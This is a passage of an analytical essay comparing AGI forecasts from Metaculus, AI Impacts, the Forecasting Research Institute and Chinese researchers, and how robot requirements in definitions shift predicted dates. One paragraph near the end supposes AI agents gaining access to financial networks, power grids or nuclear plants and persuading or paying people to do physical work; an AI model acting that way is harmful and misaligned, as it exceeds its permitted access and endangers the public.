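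Only the second question requires a robot, but its other conditions also seem harder than the first's, so the gap can't be read simply as the time robots need to catch up. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the second question on a prediction market, gives the full conditions. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an older version of the first question, lists easier ones.

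| Area | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine, with images and audio as well as text |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns; a 75th-percentile score in SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of exam questions |
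| Other digital skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical skills | None | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

Both questions require one unified system to meet all the conditions. Leading models can probably already meet the second question's exam and programming conditions, which predate ChatGPT. The tougher Turing test could take longer, even if the machine is intelligent enough. A model can reveal that it isn't human by knowing too much or answering too quickly, and its developers may have little reason to make it pass for a person.

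Adding a condition can also delay a forecast even if it isn't the hardest one. If the tougher Turing test and the model car each had an independent 70% chance of being solved by the end of 2030, the chance of both being solved by then would be 49%. The median date for the combination would be just after the end of 2030, even though the median date for each alone would be earlier. The gap between Metaculus' two dates therefore can't be a direct measure of the delay from robotics.

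Some of the easier question's conditions might even make the gap between the forecasts too small. One condition is that the model was trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which a developer that used most of the internet as training data would have trouble showing. If this requirement delays the answer to the easier question, the two levels of ability are further apart than the forecasts suggest.

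The gap between the two dates shrank from about 50 months to 38 between July and October. The date for the weaker definition moved about a year earlier, and the date with the robot condition moved almost two years earlier. Forecasters may have become more optimistic about robots, the tougher Turing test or both. On other Metaculus questions, they had already become more optimistic about robots. In October 2025, they gave a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030 (listed on the page for another question, Metaculus, 2024). By July 2026, that forecast had risen to 74% (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*).

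The robot condition is much weaker than R. Although it requires "general robotic capabilities", a single successful assembly is enough, and the robot can have any hands that suit the job. It doesn't have to work in an unfamiliar home or succeed reliably. In October 2025, the 53 people forecasting a "reliable and general household robot" predicted it for August 2032, nearly two years later than the current forecast for the first general AI system. The comparison isn't exact, because the household forecast is a year older.

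Metaculus' question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is a closer match to the model car requirement. In June 2026, its estimate was August 2030, only three months before the current median for general AI. That fits the idea that robotics is one of the slower conditions. But only 19 people had forecast on the question, and it requires robots that are on sale, while the model car requires only a demonstration.

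80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the general AI definition both too strict and too loose. A system could do remote office work but fail the robot condition, or pass every test but be unable to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. The definition doesn't explain all the disagreement about dates. In 2022, 33 people with good records of forecasting political events used the same definition and gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2048, although that was before ChatGPT.

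### Why a non-physical definition can still give a late date

Definitions of AGI without a physical requirement often don't produce earlier forecasts, which suggests that the requirement isn't the main reason for late ones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI almost entirely by non-physical work, but its median expert expects AGI in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, expect it in 2047.

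The institute requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The question is when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than when it first appears.

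The experts are even more cautious than the 2050 date suggests, because that date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they give an 80% chance. On that assumption, they see a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so AGI becomes as likely as not somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These products are approximate, since each number is a median across different people.

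The experts may be underestimating the pace of progress. When the survey began in April 2026, AI could complete software tasks that took a person about 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a new measurement had put it at just over three hours.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, used a broader definition. It asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task, including physical ones. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2047, three years earlier than the median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts, even though the institute left out most physical work.

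The same AI Impacts survey shows how much wording matters. Respondents gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than their equivalent date for machines outperforming people at every task. Yet an occupation is a collection of tasks, so such machines should be able to do every job. Perhaps people think of particular jobs, such as nursing, when a question mentions occupations, and imagine obstacles that they overlook when it mentions tasks. The 69-year difference is much larger than any plausible delay from the model car requirement in Metaculus' question.

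| Forecast | Physical ability required | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI (October 2026) | None | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system (October 2026) | Assemble one model car | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task (2023) | All physical tasks | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | Almost none | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation (2023) | All physical jobs | 2116 |

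The forecasts in the table come from different groups of people and use different definitions of AGI. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, which may make its dates earlier. In a fair test of how the physical requirement changes a forecast, the same people would give two dates, using definitions that differ only in whether they include physical work.

### When Chinese researchers expect AGI

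In 2024, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua predicted that AGI would arrive in 15 to 20 years, between 2039 and 2044. His forecast covers more than digital work, which helps explain why it sounds far more cautious than American ones. He allowed about five years for AI to reach a human standard in digital intelligence, ten in physical intelligence and 20 in biological intelligence, which connects AI to living things. The later end of his AGI range matches the biological stage, so the forecast seems to include it, although he treats the three kinds separately elsewhere.

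Zhang's digital date is therefore about 2029, two years after the current Metaculus median for weakly general AI. His physical date was about 2034, but in June 2026 he told Ge that a ChatGPT-style breakthrough in physical AI was about five years away, which implies 2031. He said commercial use of AI in biological systems would take longer. A robot breakthrough in 2031 would come well before his AGI date, so robots can't be the only reason that date is so late.

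Liang Wenfeng said in July 2024 that AGI might be two, five or ten years away, and would in any case arrive within his lifetime. His range, 2026 to 2034, ends five years before Zhang Yaqin's begins, but it includes Zhang's date for digital AI, so the two may disagree much less than they seem to. Alibaba's Wu Yongming, who defines AGI by human-like cognitive abilities, called it inevitable in September 2025 but gave no date.

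The most detailed Chinese timeline comes from a forum of scientists in Tengchong in December 2025. *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049* summarises the forum's report, which Yang Yuliang, a former president of Fudan University, presented. The report gives separate dates for AI and robots:

| Year | AI | General-purpose robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | Early AGI prototypes | Robots begin to expand beyond narrow tasks |
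| 2035 | Partial ability to improve itself | About 30% of households consider buying one |
| 2049 | Superintelligence | Fully mature, and as common as smartphones |

The report calls self-improvement essential to AGI and argues that it can't develop in a purely digital environment, because AI must learn by sensing forces, temperatures and spatial limits in the real world. This resembles Zhang Bo's view, but E and R still need to stay separate, because in the report's timeline AI starts to improve itself through physical experience around 2035, 14 years before general-purpose robots mature. The report's AGI date is unclear, because the 2030 prototypes come before the self-improvement it considers essential. An AGI that met the report's description probably couldn't arrive before 2035.

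The Tengchong report is a collective vision, not a survey, so it can't show how many Chinese scientists agree with its dates. For an older survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2016 when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. This definition of AGI includes physical work. The median forecast was 28 years for researchers who took their first degree in China and 76 years for those who took it in the United States.

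The result is too old to show what either group thinks now, and many of the Chinese-educated researchers may have been working abroad. Still, it is a reason not to assume that researchers in China expect AGI to come late because embodiment is popular there. Qian describes the Chinese idea of self-improvement through physical experience as much slower than the software loop that American companies expect, but this compares two theories, and a researcher in China could accept either.

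### Which disagreements remain

American forecasts also vary in what they cover. Anthropic said in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which is sceptical of the date, quotes a definition that begins with intellectual abilities at the level of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, defines AGI differently. According to Qian, he means machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Anthropic's forecast could therefore come true without AGI having arrived by Zheng's definition.

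People also disagree about AGI for reasons other than whether its definition includes physical tasks. Even if Liang and Zhang Bo agreed to discuss only digital AGI, they would still disagree about whether it needs physical experience first. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect non-physical AGI decades later than Metaculus forecasters expect a system that can also assemble a model car. Most of that gap must come from differences in the required level of ability and in who is forecasting.

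### Why a late embodied date doesn't mean late effects

If the definition of AGI requires a capable robot, AGI could still be decades away when a digital system transforms office work. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect large effects even before AI meets the institute's non-physical definition of AGI. They gave a 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least as large as electricity's (35% for an impact comparable to electricity's, 24% to agriculture's and 11% to that of the rise of humans), but only about a 20% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039.

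Chinese companies also don't have to believe in digital AGI to help build it. Coding agents are useful whatever a company believes about intelligence, and Qian notes that Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot are all investing heavily in them. If she is right, a widespread belief in China that AGI needs a body would do little to slow digital AI there.

The most serious risks could also arise before capable robots exist. Zhang Yaqin told Ge that a technical failure could be catastrophic if groups of AI agents or robots gained access to financial networks, power grids or nuclear power stations. An agent could reach some of these systems through a computer. It could also persuade or pay a person to do physical work, so its lack of a body would offer limited protection.

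Metaculus' forecasters seem to think superintelligence could arrive before a machine meets the site's full definition of general AI. Their median estimate is that the first superintelligent AI will come 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI system. The sum is only a rough guide, because medians don't add exactly and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, it might be too late to start worrying about superintelligence once a robot can assemble the model car.

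Physical work limits how much digital AI can change. If physical work takes up 40% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project goes only 2.5 times as fast. A digital AGI could design a hospital in an afternoon, but builders would still need months or years to put it up. Slow robotics could therefore reduce the economic gains from digital AGI without delaying the first ones.

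For physical jobs, the largest effects would probably come some time after R. Companies can copy software almost instantly, but they have to manufacture every robot. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Billions of people do physical work, so even 10 million robots would add less than 1% to that workforce, unless each robot did the work of several people.
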